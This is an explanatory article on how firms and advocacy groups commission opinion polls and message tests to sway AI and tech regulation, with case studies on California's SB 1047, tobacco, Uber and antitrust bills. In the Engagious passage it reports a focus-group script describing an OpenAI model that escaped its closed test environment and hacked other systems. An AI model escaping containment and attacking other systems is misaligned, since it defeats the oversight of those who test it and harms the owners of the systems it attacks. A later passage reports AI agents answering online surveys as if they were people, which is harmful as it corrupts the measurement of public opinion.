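# How technology firms use commissioned opinion research to shape AI rules

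## What commissioned opinion research is and why rule-makers use it

Commissioned opinion research is survey work that a party with a stake in the results pays for, usually by hiring an outside polling firm. Buyers include companies, unions, campaign groups and trade associations, which firms fund to represent their industry. Some buyers keep the results to themselves and use them to plan campaigns. Others present them to legislators and regulators as evidence of what the public wants. Both technology firms and their critics now do this when a government proposes rules for artificial intelligence (AI).

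In the summer of 2024 California's legislators had sharply conflicting evidence of this kind on Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Rosenblatt (2024) polled likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business association that opposed the bill, and found 28% in favour (*California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) put support at 77%. The magazine The American Prospect reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, had paid for the survey. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter rules, found 59% support in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. Each poll questioned between 800 and 1,005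 Californians, and all three took place within three months of one another.

### From the client's aim to the official's desk

A commissioned poll starts with something the client wants an official to do. There is usually a bill or proposed rule, a decision date, and a group of undecided officials. In *From Hootie to Harry (and Louise)*, an article on interest-group polling for the Brookings Institution, the political scientist Burdett Loomis (2003) observed that a group may care little about national opinion and a great deal about opinion in the ten congressional districts where lawmakers remain undecided. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, polled even more narrowly, surveying 866 likely voters in one California district and 637 in one Massachusetts district, the districts of the two representatives whose AI bill it opposed.

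A message test uses a survey or focus groups to find which arguments persuade people, and clients with enough money often buy one before settling on a public message. Loomis described one that the telephone company Verizon bought from the firm Public Opinion Strategies when Verizon faced a proposal to break it up. The pollsters measured how many people knew of the proposal and how they reacted to its possible consequences. They also identified which messages helped Verizon and which would "deflate our opposition", then used focus groups to refine the wording for advertisements and press work. Verizon kept the data private.

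Supporters of stricter AI rules use the same technique. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) records two rounds of focus groups in which participants turned a dial to register their reactions to a script as they heard it. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment and hacked others. The new script was far more persuasive. Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored well.

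A client can use what it learns this way in the questionnaire for a poll it means to publish. Client and pollster settle the wording, the order of the questions, and what respondents hear before the key question. Loomis's example is a 2003 poll that the firm Zogby conducted for an association of American road builders. Respondents first answered 20 questions that led them to think of highways as a matter of national security and public infrastructure. Zogby then asked whether they would support two cents more on the gasoline tax for roads, bridges and mass transit, and they did, by 64% to 34%. Zogby did not ask them to choose between that tax and one for health care or the military. A client who owns the data can also withhold it, and Loomis wondered whether the road builders would have released the poll had it gone the other way.

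Next the firm has to find respondents. The cheaper method is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards, after seeing an advertisement or an offer. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to fellow pollsters, Gary Langer (2026) described a panel company that said it recruited "by invitation", by which it meant a banner advertisement on social media. Another company recommended paying respondents at least $8 an hour, or 67 cents for a five-minute survey. A probability panel costs more because the firm draws addresses or telephone numbers at random and then has to persuade the people it reaches to join. Firms can also work from the official list of voters, as David Binder Research did in California, and contact people by telephone, email and text message.

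No method yields a sample that mirrors the public, so pollsters weight the results, counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily and answers from overrepresented groups less. Pew Research Center (2020), a non-partisan US research organisation, warned that adjusting only for age, race and sex is not enough, and that a poll that ignores education can be badly wrong.

The firm delivers a topline, which gives each question's exact wording and the overall percentages, and a one- or two-page memo of the findings the client wants people to notice. Rosenblatt addressed his memo to "Interested Parties" and put the question wording after the summary. The Chamber then got its numbers into the newsletter *Politico California* just before the final votes on SB 1047. According to The American Prospect, the full results went online only later that day, after most readers would have seen the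 headline figure. David Binder Research was also selective, printing the description of the bill that drew 77% support but not the further information that raised support to 82%.

Lobbyists also use polls in meetings with officials or their staff, where they can cite a number instead of giving a general assurance about voters. Loomis thought the most useful number is often about the official more than the policy, and comes from a question such as "If Senator Smith votes for this, would you be more or less likely to support her at the next election?"

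### Four products

Firms can buy message tests as well as polls made for publication, and when these tests become public, readers can easily mistake their results for public opinion. The Rainey Center, a US think tank, published *Data Centers* (2026), a survey of 1,010 registered voters, without naming a funder. Overall, 29% of voters viewed data centres favourably and 48% unfavourably. The survey then tested eight arguments for building them and ranked each by its net effect. The claim that opponents had spread lies about power and water use ranked first at +37 points, and a warning that family photos might end up on Chinese servers ranked last at +24. A separate statement about recycled cooling water made 37% of voters more supportive and 6% less so. The Rainey Center concluded that opposition rested on misinformation, but these voters had just heard the case for data centres without any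 rebuttal. The +37 can help a campaign choose its advertisements, but a legislator who wants to know where voters stand should look at the 29% and the 48%.

Firms also survey their own users or workers. A ride-hailing company can survey its drivers, and an online marketplace can survey its sellers. Such a survey may be the only evidence about a group, because outsiders can't reach its members without the firm's contact list. Control of that list also lets the firm decide who gets a chance to answer. People who have left the platform are usually missing, and those who remain may depend on the company for their income.

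The last product, a campaign for signatures, comments or endorsements, uses no sample. The firm contacts people who are likely to agree and helps them say so to an official. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) described how Google used email to recruit small businesses against a California browser-privacy bill without opposing it in its own name. It had done the same in 2024 against a similar bill, which the governor vetoed. The businesses may well have meant what they said, but an official who counts their letters can't tell how many other people read the email and deleted it.

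### Why officials want the numbers and firms supply them

Most legislators have no poll of their own district on the bill in front of them. Even researchers rarely have good measures of district opinion on specific legislative proposals, as Giger et al. noted. The gap matters because legislators often misjudge what their constituents think, and Butler and Nickerson reported in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* that legislators who received district survey results in a field experiment voted more in line with them.

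Interest groups are well placed to fill this gap. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, pointed out that many of them hire polling firms to track opinion by district, and use the results to decide whom to lobby and to inform the legislators they meet. On this account, a commissioned poll can serve the public by giving legislators information about voters that nobody else has paid to collect, which they can use to defend a vote. Whether it does so depends on the poll's quality, which legislators can rarely check. *Survey Says…*, a Hartford Business Journal article on lobbying in Connecticut, attributed this to lack of time and added that sponsors usually leave out the methodology anyway. Its main example was a group of insurance companies that ran advertisements about the industry's contribution to the state and then commissioned a poll, in which 93% of residents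 agreed that insurers were important to the economy.

Commissioned polls appeal to firms because they look neutral. Loomis argued that even people who claim to distrust polls treat a percentage as a measurement, so a figure from a polling company carries weight that the same claim from a lobbyist would not. He also argued that groups want accurate polls for internal use, because a biased one would mislead their own campaign, but that they are more likely to manipulate findings the more publicly they present them. He admitted that the evidence for this was mixed, since some groups pair a Republican pollster with a Democratic one and publish the results in great detail.

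Loomis worried that polling favoured whoever could afford it, but polls have since become cheaper. By 2020, according to Pew Research Center, anyone with a few thousand dollars could run a national poll. Small advocacy groups now use polls as openly as companies do. AIPI says it means to build relationships with lawmakers through its polling and to pressure them to act.

However, when Walgrave and Soontjens surveyed almost 900 politicians in five countries for *How politicians learn about public opinion*, the politicians rated direct contact with citizens and the traditional news media as the most useful sources, ahead of polls. That may help explain why sponsors work so hard to get polls into the press, and why they pay for campaigns that produce letters and calls from constituents.

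### What the margin of error covers

Nearly every published poll carries a margin of error. It measures how far the result from a random sample is likely to differ from the true figure by chance alone. At the usual 95% level of confidence, for a percentage p (written as a fraction) and n interviews, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin of error. For the Chamber's 1,005 interviews, 0.25 divided by 1,005 is about 0.00025, the square root of that is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points, which matches the ±3.09 that Rosenblatt reported. Because n is under the square root, a pollster needs four times as many interviews to halve the margin. Chance error of this size cannot explain a gap between 28% support and 59% or 77%.

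AIPI interviewed 1,000 people, almost the same number as the other poll, but gave its margin of error as ±5.2 points. The most likely reason is that AIPI allowed for weighting, which makes a sample only as precise as a smaller unweighted one. A margin of ±5.2 points corresponds to about 355 unweighted interviews. If AIPI did make this correction, the other poll reported a smaller margin because its pollster left the correction out, not because the poll was more precise.

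The formula leaves out other errors. Pew Research Center lists people who decline to take part, people the survey had no chance of reaching, and questions that fail to measure what they should. Elections show how much these errors add, because polls can be checked against the results. G. Elliott Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US election polls with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, when chance alone would produce 5%. Part of that difference comes from guessing who will vote, which matters less in a poll about policy. But a poll about an AI bill has no election result to check it against, so its errors may never be noticed.

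The formula for the margin of sampling error assumes random selection, so it doesn't suit opt-in panels, whose members select themselves. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested probability and opt-in panels against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Langer noted that the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, calls it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample.

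Some respondents to online surveys may be AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed could be humans pasting in answers. On the worst platform, the suspect responses were enough to shift the average answer to an opinion question, and a margin of error would not reveal that shift.

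### Advocacy research and deception

Critics of a poll often call it a "push poll", but the term has a narrower meaning than most of them intend. AAPOR's statement on the practice (2022) defines a push poll as telemarketing disguised as research. Callers ask thousands of people one or a few questions, all of them strongly negative or strongly positive about a single candidate or issue. They conceal who they are and have no interest in the answers. The statement contrasts this with the message test, which may also contain harsh claims but typically has a random sample of 400 to 1,500 people, a longer questionnaire and a caller who names the firm. In Roll Call's *Please don't call it a push poll* (2017), the pollster Mark Mellman said his profession had long agreed on the difference.

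Unlike a push poll, a poll with a slanted question records the answers, but the wording pushes respondents toward one of them. Loomis's example is a poll for the Augusta National Golf Club, which was resisting calls from the campaigner Martha Burk to admit women. It asked respondents to agree or disagree that Burk's actions were "insulting to women". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was also complaining about wording when he called the Chamber's question a push poll. He was using the term loosely, since the firm gave its name and interviewing 1,005 people would not sway an electorate of millions.

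Paying for a poll, testing arguments and publishing the favourable results are all ordinary advocacy, and AAPOR accepts even the one-sided language of message tests. It asks whether the survey contains false or misleading statements and whether it treats respondents fairly. These criteria protect respondents, but officials who read the results also need protection from clients who publish a percentage without the question behind it, present the result of a message test as settled opinion, or hide who paid. AAPOR lets pollsters withhold the client's name during an interview because knowing it could bias the answers. That reason no longer applies once the interviews are over, yet David Binder Research's memo on SB 1047 did not name the client.

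## Industry surveys in earlier regulatory fights

Companies polled the public about their own regulation for decades before anyone proposed rules for AI. Outsiders can study the tobacco industry's surveys most closely, because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release internal files. Technology firms have released no comparable archive, so most of what outsiders know about their polling comes from what the firms chose to publish.

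### Tobacco's private polls

The Tobacco Institute, the American cigarette makers' trade association, relied on the Roper Organization to track public opinion, with surveys in 1974, 1976 and 1978. Roper asked smokers, for example, whether they lit up without thinking when indoors with other people or looked around first. Many of the findings were unfavorable to the Institute. According to SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions*, Roper reported in 1976 that support for separating smokers from nonsmokers in most public places was widespread and growing. In a separate survey by the firm Chilton, the share of smokers who agreed with restricting smoking in public places rose from 42% in 1970 to 51% in 1975.

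*Roper Survey 780000 Highlights of the Study* (1978), a handwritten summary of the survey's lessons, says that anti-smoking organisations had already convinced smokers that smoking harmed them. It warns that these organisations would soon convince non-smokers that tobacco smoke harmed them as well, and lists strategies for stopping the movement. The difference matters a great deal for regulation, because people may accept a risk that smokers take with their own health, but someone who thinks a colleague's cigarettes are making her ill has a reason to want a law.

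Earlier that year, industry researchers had identified six issues that decided whether the public found smoking socially acceptable. *SOSAS Research Identified the Following Six Issue Areas* (1978) lists them as passive smoking, annoyance and courtesy, social cost, government intrusion, the industry's credibility and the image of the smoker, and suggests courses of action. Both documents show the industry using opinion research as a warning system. Neither proves that anyone carried out the strategies, and summaries like these omit the sample and question wording a reader would need to judge the surveys.

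In March 1997, when Philip Morris faced proposals to make cigarette companies disclose their ingredients, it hired Roper Starch to interview a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that 74% of smokers and 73% of non-smokers supported disclosure. Support fell to 46% and 42% when the question was whether consumers had a right to know the exact amount of each ingredient. Only 38% of smokers and 35% of non-smokers thought there was too little regulation of food and its labelling, while well over half of each group thought so about the sale and marketing of tobacco. The paper suggests that this comparison may have prompted Philip Morris's communications advisers to warn, in a "fact sheet", that an ingredients law could extend to Big Macs.

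Roper Starch then asked which arguments against ingredient regulation people found strongest. This was effectively a message test, and the company learned from it that it should talk about hamburgers instead of defending cigarettes. If the company had published the survey, it would have had to explain away the 74%.

The tobacco industry also used commissioned research with legislators. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* traces reports that appeared under the names of the International Advertising Association and the academic J. J. Boddewyn. Boddewyn described their 16-country study, which was not a poll, at US House of Representatives hearings in 1986, 1987 and 1989. Before the 1989 hearing, the Tobacco Institute asked for him and three other university-based experts to be invited. The documents are much less informative about the polls the industry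 published on smoking restrictions, so they don't allow a fair comparison between what it learned in private and what it announced.

### Uber's driver surveys

Uber, by contrast, published and used its surveys. The ride-hailing company treated its drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or employee benefits, and courts and city councils were questioning this arrangement. Uber hired the Benenson Strategy Group, a polling firm that had worked for Barack Obama's presidential campaigns, to survey drivers online. Hall and Krueger (2016) reported the 2014 and 2015 surveys in *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners*. In *Findings from our recent survey of likely 2020 Voters and app-based Drivers*, Markel and Strimple (2020) reported a 2020 survey that Benenson ran with the Republican-leaning GS Strategy Group.

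| Interviews | Drivers who answered | Response rate | Prominent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 601, in 20 markets | 11% | 79% would rather be contractors than employees |
| November 2015 | 833, in 25 markets | about 10% | 81% were satisfied with Uber |
| July 2020 | 1,002, across the US | not in the memo | 82% supported Uber's plan for contractors with some benefits |

The 2014 survey reached the public in an economics paper by Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist who had chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Jonathan Hall, Uber's head of policy research. Krueger told The Daily Princetonian that Uber had approached him in December 2014 for "independent analysis" of the survey and its other data (*Krueger paper on Uber receives push back*, 2015). The first version of the paper, released on 22 January 2015, disclosed that Krueger had worked under contract with Uber,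 on terms that gave him "full discretion over the content of the report" (Hall and Krueger, 2015).

Hall and Krueger also disclosed the response rate. About nine in ten of the drivers Benenson invited did not reply, so those who did may not have been typical. Hall and Krueger checked the weighted sample against Uber's records and found that respondents' average hours and hourly earnings were close to those of all drivers. The check was sensible, but it could cover only what Uber already records. Two drivers with the same hours and pay may feel differently about the company, and the more satisfied one may be more likely to answer. The Daily Dot reported that some drivers feared Uber would freeze their accounts if they gave negative answers, although the company had promised anonymity.

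Harry Campbell, who writes a blog for drivers called The Rideshare Guy, ran a survey in the winter after Benenson's 2015 poll. Only 48% of his respondents agreed that they were satisfied with driving for Uber, compared with 81% in Benenson's poll. Campbell is not a pollster, his respondents came heavily from the biggest cities, and Uber had just cut fares in many markets. Neither figure measures all drivers, but the gap gives some idea of how much the results depend on who chooses to answer.

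The 79% figure has a different weakness. Hall and Krueger wrote that drivers had chosen between descriptions of employment and independent contractor relationships, but did not print the descriptions. *A leading economist who took Uber's money and delivered favorable results* printed them. In Benenson's wording, an employee could be eligible for a minimum wage, health care and other benefits but "would not have the flexibility to set your own schedule", while a contractor would have the flexibility and none of the benefits.

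Janine Berg, an economist at the International Labour Organization, and Hannah Johnston, then a doctoral candidate, criticised this question in *Too Good to Be True?* (2019), published in the same journal as Hall and Krueger's paper. The question made drivers choose between employment and flexible hours, although US labour law does not require employers to fix their employees' hours. Benenson also didn't tell drivers that an employee's minimum wage would cover the time spent driving to pick up a passenger. Berg and Johnston added that the sample was biased and that Hall and Krueger had reported findings selectively and overstated drivers' earnings by leaving out some of the costs of the job. Hall and Krueger's six-page *Reply to the Comment by Berg and Johnston* (2019) appeared in the same issue as the critique.

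The trade-off in the question has some basis, since a company that owes a minimum wage for every hour a driver is logged on has a motive to limit who logs on and when. But Benenson presented this forecast of how Uber would react to a law to respondents as a fact about employment. Hall and Krueger had some support from a source with no stake in Uber. In a 2005 survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 82% of independent contractors preferred their arrangement to a traditional job and 9% did not. Those contractors included many established consultants and tradespeople, so the figure is weak evidence about drivers in particular, but it makes a majority for contractor status believable. Benenson's wording leaves it unclear how large that majority was, and whether it would have held if drivers had been offered employment with flexible hours.

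Uber released the 2015 results on 7 December, about a week before Seattle's council was due to vote on letting drivers unionise. *New Uber Survey Shows Most Drivers Are "Satisfied"* (The Stranger, 2015) reported the objections of Working Washington, a labour-backed group that supported the ordinance. The results did not show the council what drivers earned. They also counted each driver equally, regardless of hours worked. This matters because 52% of drivers in 2015 had a full-time job elsewhere, according to Hall and Krueger's own data. Results weighted by hours would be more useful to a council worried about people who live on their fares.

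BuzzFeed News' *Uber-Sponsored Survey Says 81% Of Drivers Are Satisfied With Uber* reported the poll alongside a ruling by Judge Edward Chen, who had let drivers sue Uber as a class. Chen had written of 400 drivers' views that nothing showed Uber had selected the drivers at random, or that their responses were free from "the taint of biased questions". BuzzFeed described those views as a similar survey, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *'Sharing Economy' Woes* makes clear that they were declarations, or written statements to the court, which Uber had submitted. Chen's remarks are a good guide to how a judge treats opinions that a company has gathered, but he was not ruling on Benenson's polls.

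In 2020 Uber and its competitors asked Californians to pass Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would keep app-based drivers as contractors and give them some benefits. That summer, Benenson and GS Strategy ran a national poll on a similar plan of Uber's own, not on the measure itself. Pollsters told drivers and 1,301 likely voters that drivers would "receive more benefits than they currently receive", without saying how much more, and 82% of drivers and 76% of voters supported the plan. Like earlier polls, this one also combined employee status with other conditions. Asked whether they would continue as employees who had to work full-time hours on a set schedule and report to a boss, 70% of drivers said they would not want to.

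A company that polls both drivers and voters can use the drivers' answers to persuade voters. Markel and Strimple wrote in the memo that 79% of voters would be more likely to favour the policy if most drivers backed it, and added that 82% of drivers did.

Uber went on using it that way after the measure passed with a little under 60% of the vote. In reply to a human rights organisation's questions about a similar initiative in Massachusetts, Uber (2021) attributed the victory largely to what drivers had said they wanted. It cited a survey by the polling firm Edelman Intelligence and another by a research firm it did not name, in which 82% of drivers were happy that the measure had passed. It also cited a survey by The Rideshare Guy, the blog whose readers had contradicted Uber's satisfaction figures, in which over 60% had been in favour beforehand. In the same letter, Uber objected that a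 workers' group's study of New York delivery workers probably underrepresented women, part-timers and people who don't deliver by bike. That may well be right, but a survey of a blog's readers deserves the same scrutiny.

### Polls against competition bills

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six bills to curb the power of the largest technology companies. Much of the polling against them came from the American Edge Project, which presented itself as a coalition for American innovation. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog openly critical of the industry, reported in *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* that the group's first tax filing showed a single donation of $4 million. Facebook had told the Washington Post that it was contributing, and the watchdog concluded that Facebook was the only funder. A later news investigation, *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a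 war against regulation*, also described the group as the creation of a single corporation.

Between October 2020 and September 2021, American Edge bought five polls from Ipsos, a large market research company. By the end of October 2020 it had spent $494,705 on "Polling/Communications/Content", a category that covers more than polls. The group's advisers, including former senators from both parties, then quoted the results in opinion articles. They reported that 85% of voters agreed that technology companies make products that improve our lives, and that 81% thought it dangerous for the US to fall behind other countries in technology. Both statements are easy to agree with, and a person can agree with both and still want Congress to pass all six bills.

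In September 2021, Ipsos polled 708 registered voters in 32 closely fought congressional districts. American Edge Project's *Nine-in-Ten Voters in Key Frontline Districts* claimed there was "virtually no constituency" for breaking up technology companies, because only 14% supported it. Another 42% thought the industry should face no more regulation than it already did, and the remaining 44% gave some other answer. By American Edge's own account, many voters wanted regulation short of a break-up. The group also called regulating technology companies a low priority. Respondents rated it below national security, jobs and health care, but 65% considered it a top or major priority.

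Groups that wanted stricter rules got very different answers that year. Change Research polled registered voters for the Center for American Progress Action Fund and Public Citizen, and 73% said that the government should break up big technology companies, according to ITPro's *Most Americans want to regulate big tech*. Vox and Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, found 59% support. The 14%, 59% and 73% figures are not estimates of the same quantity. ITPro's account suggests that Change Research asked about a break-up together with its benefit, reducing the companies' power. In the Ipsos poll, a break-up seems to have been the most drastic option on a list, so respondents who wanted milder regulation could choose another option.

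Both camps also asked voters about candidates, and both described those candidates in damaging terms. Ipsos described a candidate who supported regulation that "limits access" to services such as Amazon Prime and Google Maps, and 52% said they could never vote for such a person. Edison Research's *U.S. Likely Voters Study Topline Results* (2022), a poll for the Tech Oversight Project, described a candidate who had taken donations from large technology companies and then "blocked efforts to hold them accountable to the law", and 67% said they were less likely to support that candidate. Neither question tested how voters would respond to a legislator's vote for or against an actual bill.

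To reach officials, American Edge put its poll results in sponsored messages in newsletters that Congress reads, including Politico's *Morning Tech*. Politico's marketing department told the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that *Morning Tech* reached 82% of Senate offices and 43% of House offices. The watchdog estimated that American Edge spent $935,000 on newsletter sponsorships between February and October 2021, almost twice what it had reported spending on polls and content in its first year.

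Opposing groups also polled voters in 2022 on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The Tech Oversight Project's *Senate Battleground Voters Overwhelmingly Support Antitrust Measures and Reining In Big Tech* (2022) reported 76% support in a Hart Research poll of 1,200 likely voters in four states. Less than two months later, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, reported that 70% of likely voters opposed the bill. The Chamber's poll, *Anti-Trust Regulations* (2022), had described the proposal in terms of losing Google Maps in search results and guaranteed fast shipping from Amazon.

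The Chamber's pollster also asked voters to name the single most important issue for Congress, and 1% chose regulating technology companies. The gap between this result and American Edge's 65% shows that a "priority" means little unless readers know whether respondents could pick several issues or only one. Investors also followed such polls. Fortune (2022) reported that an analyst at the investment research firm Evercore ISI took a poll by Chamber of Progress, a group funded by large technology companies, as a sign that Apple faced less risk of Congress passing major legislation.

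Industry groups continued to publish such surveys in 2025. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, reported in its *February 2025 National Antitrust Survey Memo* (2025) that 61% of voters wanted the Trump administration to take "a different approach" to the antitrust cases it had inherited from President Biden, while 19% wanted it to continue them. "A different approach" could mean dropping a case or pursuing it harder. NetChoice also published the arguments that had scored best, which would once have been kept private. TechNet's *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025) opened with the finding that 95% of voters considered American technology products useful, much as American Edge had done four years earlier.

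### How far funding shifts results

Loomis expected groups to want the truth from a private poll and to be more tempted to distort a public one. The tobacco files support him on private polls. Roper told the Tobacco Institute that support for separating smokers was growing, and Roper Starch told Philip Morris that three-quarters of smokers wanted disclosure. Uber and American Edge, by contrast, announced almost entirely favorable results in their published polls. But this is weak evidence, because it compares different industries in different decades. A proper test would compare one company's private and published polls on the same subject. Published material also contains unwelcome figures beyond the headline. Markel and Strimple, for instance, reported that 84% of drivers wanted more benefits as long as they could keep their flexibility.

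Election polls give a cleaner measure of a sponsor's influence. Campaigns sometimes release their own private polls, and analysts at the website FiveThirtyEight found that these were biased toward the sponsor's candidate by roughly four or five points on average. A campaign can get a similar result from honest polls by releasing only the best one. Suppose it runs five polls of 1,000 people in a tied two-candidate race. Each candidate's share typically varies by about 1.6 points by chance, and the best of the five polls will on average overstate the candidate's share by about 1.2 times that, or nearly 2 points. It understates the opponent's share by the same amount, so the released poll shows an average lead of almost 4 points.

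Commissioned polls on policy can be much further off than those on elections. The 59-point gap between American Edge's 14% and Change Research's 73% is far too wide for selective release to explain. An election poll's question has to more or less match the ballot, but the sponsor of a policy poll can choose what to ask. A regulator therefore should not correct a poll about a bill by subtracting the four or five points found in election polls.

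Medicine has the largest body of research on how funding relates to results, though the comparison with surveys is loose because drug trials measure patients' health, not their opinions. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooling studies that compared trials by funder. Industry-sponsored trials were about 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did as well as other trials on standard checks such as random allocation, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment, so careless work can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from choices such as which rival treatment to test against, which outcomes to measure and which trials to publish.

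Polling has close equivalents to those choices. Benenson and Ipsos are experienced firms, and the doubts about their work for Uber and American Edge mostly concern what the client wanted to ask. Companies must register many medical trials in advance, so a reviewer can look for unpublished ones, but pollsters keep no such register. The Tech Transparency Project counted five Ipsos polls for American Edge, but outsiders cannot tell whether the group commissioned more.

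## How the description of a bill changes the answer

Few voters follow a bill through a state legislature, so a pollster usually has to describe it before asking their opinion. For many respondents, that description is all they know about the bill, and in a commissioned poll the client has approved the description. Rosenblatt, whose firm Bold Decision ran the California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047, asked voters how much they had recently heard about AI (87% said "a lot" or "some") but not whether they had heard of the bill.

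### Opinions formed during the interview

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people answer survey questions without holding a real opinion. He used a study that had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and examined a question on whether the government should leave areas such as electric power and housing to private business. Among people who gave an opinion, only about 13 in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer interval should have produced more disagreement. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on this question and that the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

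In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a similar share with the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, which was real but obscure. They argued that these respondents inferred from the name what the law would probably do, then gave a sensible answer about that imagined law. A pollster's three-sentence description gives respondents much more to infer from than a name does.

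Researchers measure the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. Donald Rugg published an early example in 1941. In one half of his American sample, 54% said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. In the other half, 75% said it should not allow them, a gap of 21 points between answers with the same practical meaning. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found a large gap. They also found that adding the words "or oppose" to a question made almost no difference, while adding an actual argument against the proposal moved some respondents to oppose it.

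The effect can be larger when the wording touches on something people already feel strongly about. Since the 1980s, the General Social Survey, an academic survey of Americans, has asked one part of its sample about spending on "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". In the early years, roughly a quarter said the country spent too little on welfare, while more than 60% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that 85% of respondents would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, but only 45% when it began with the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations tended to answer according to their own values.

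Most Americans have views about poverty and free speech, so non-attitudes can't explain all of these effects. The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold many considerations, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever ones are on their minds at the time. A voter may fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon and also hope that it will bring jobs to her town. If a pollster reminds her of only one of these just before asking about an AI bill, the reminder will largely determine her answer.

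### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 was hard to describe briefly, and it changed while pollsters were asking about it. The version in print from early July to mid-August 2024 was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to The American Prospect, $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model.

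Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a protocol for testing it for dangers. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and could not have released it if that risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. A new Frontier Model Division in the state government would have received the reports. From 2026 the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

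The legislature weakened the bill on 15 August. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the changes. The AI company Anthropic had requested the most important ones. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and replaced the Frontier Model Division with a smaller Board of Frontier Models. Both houses passed this version by large margins at the end of August, and it went to Governor Gavin Newsom.

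### Eight polls on one bill

Between May and September 2024, pollsters asked about the bill at least eight times, and supporters of the bill paid for most of these polls. Besides those already described, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) surveyed voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored the bill. The AI Policy Institute ran a September poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and reported it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Political scientists at three California universities, who had no stake in the bill, conducted USC's *State poll* (2024).

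| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm (David Binder Research) | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not in the memo |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 California voters | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce (Bold Decision) | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
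| AIPI | late August | California voters | 70% | not in The American Prospect's report |
| Economic Security Project Action (YouGov) | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |
| California State University, Long Beach, with USC | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters | 57% | 15% |

The Chamber's poll and the joint poll each questioned about a thousand likely voters online, and their figures for support are 34 points apart. The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is 4.7 points for margins of 3.1 and 3.5. Even if both polls had the ±5.2 points that AIPI reported in July, its most cautious figure, the margin for the difference would be 7.4 points, less than a quarter of the gap.

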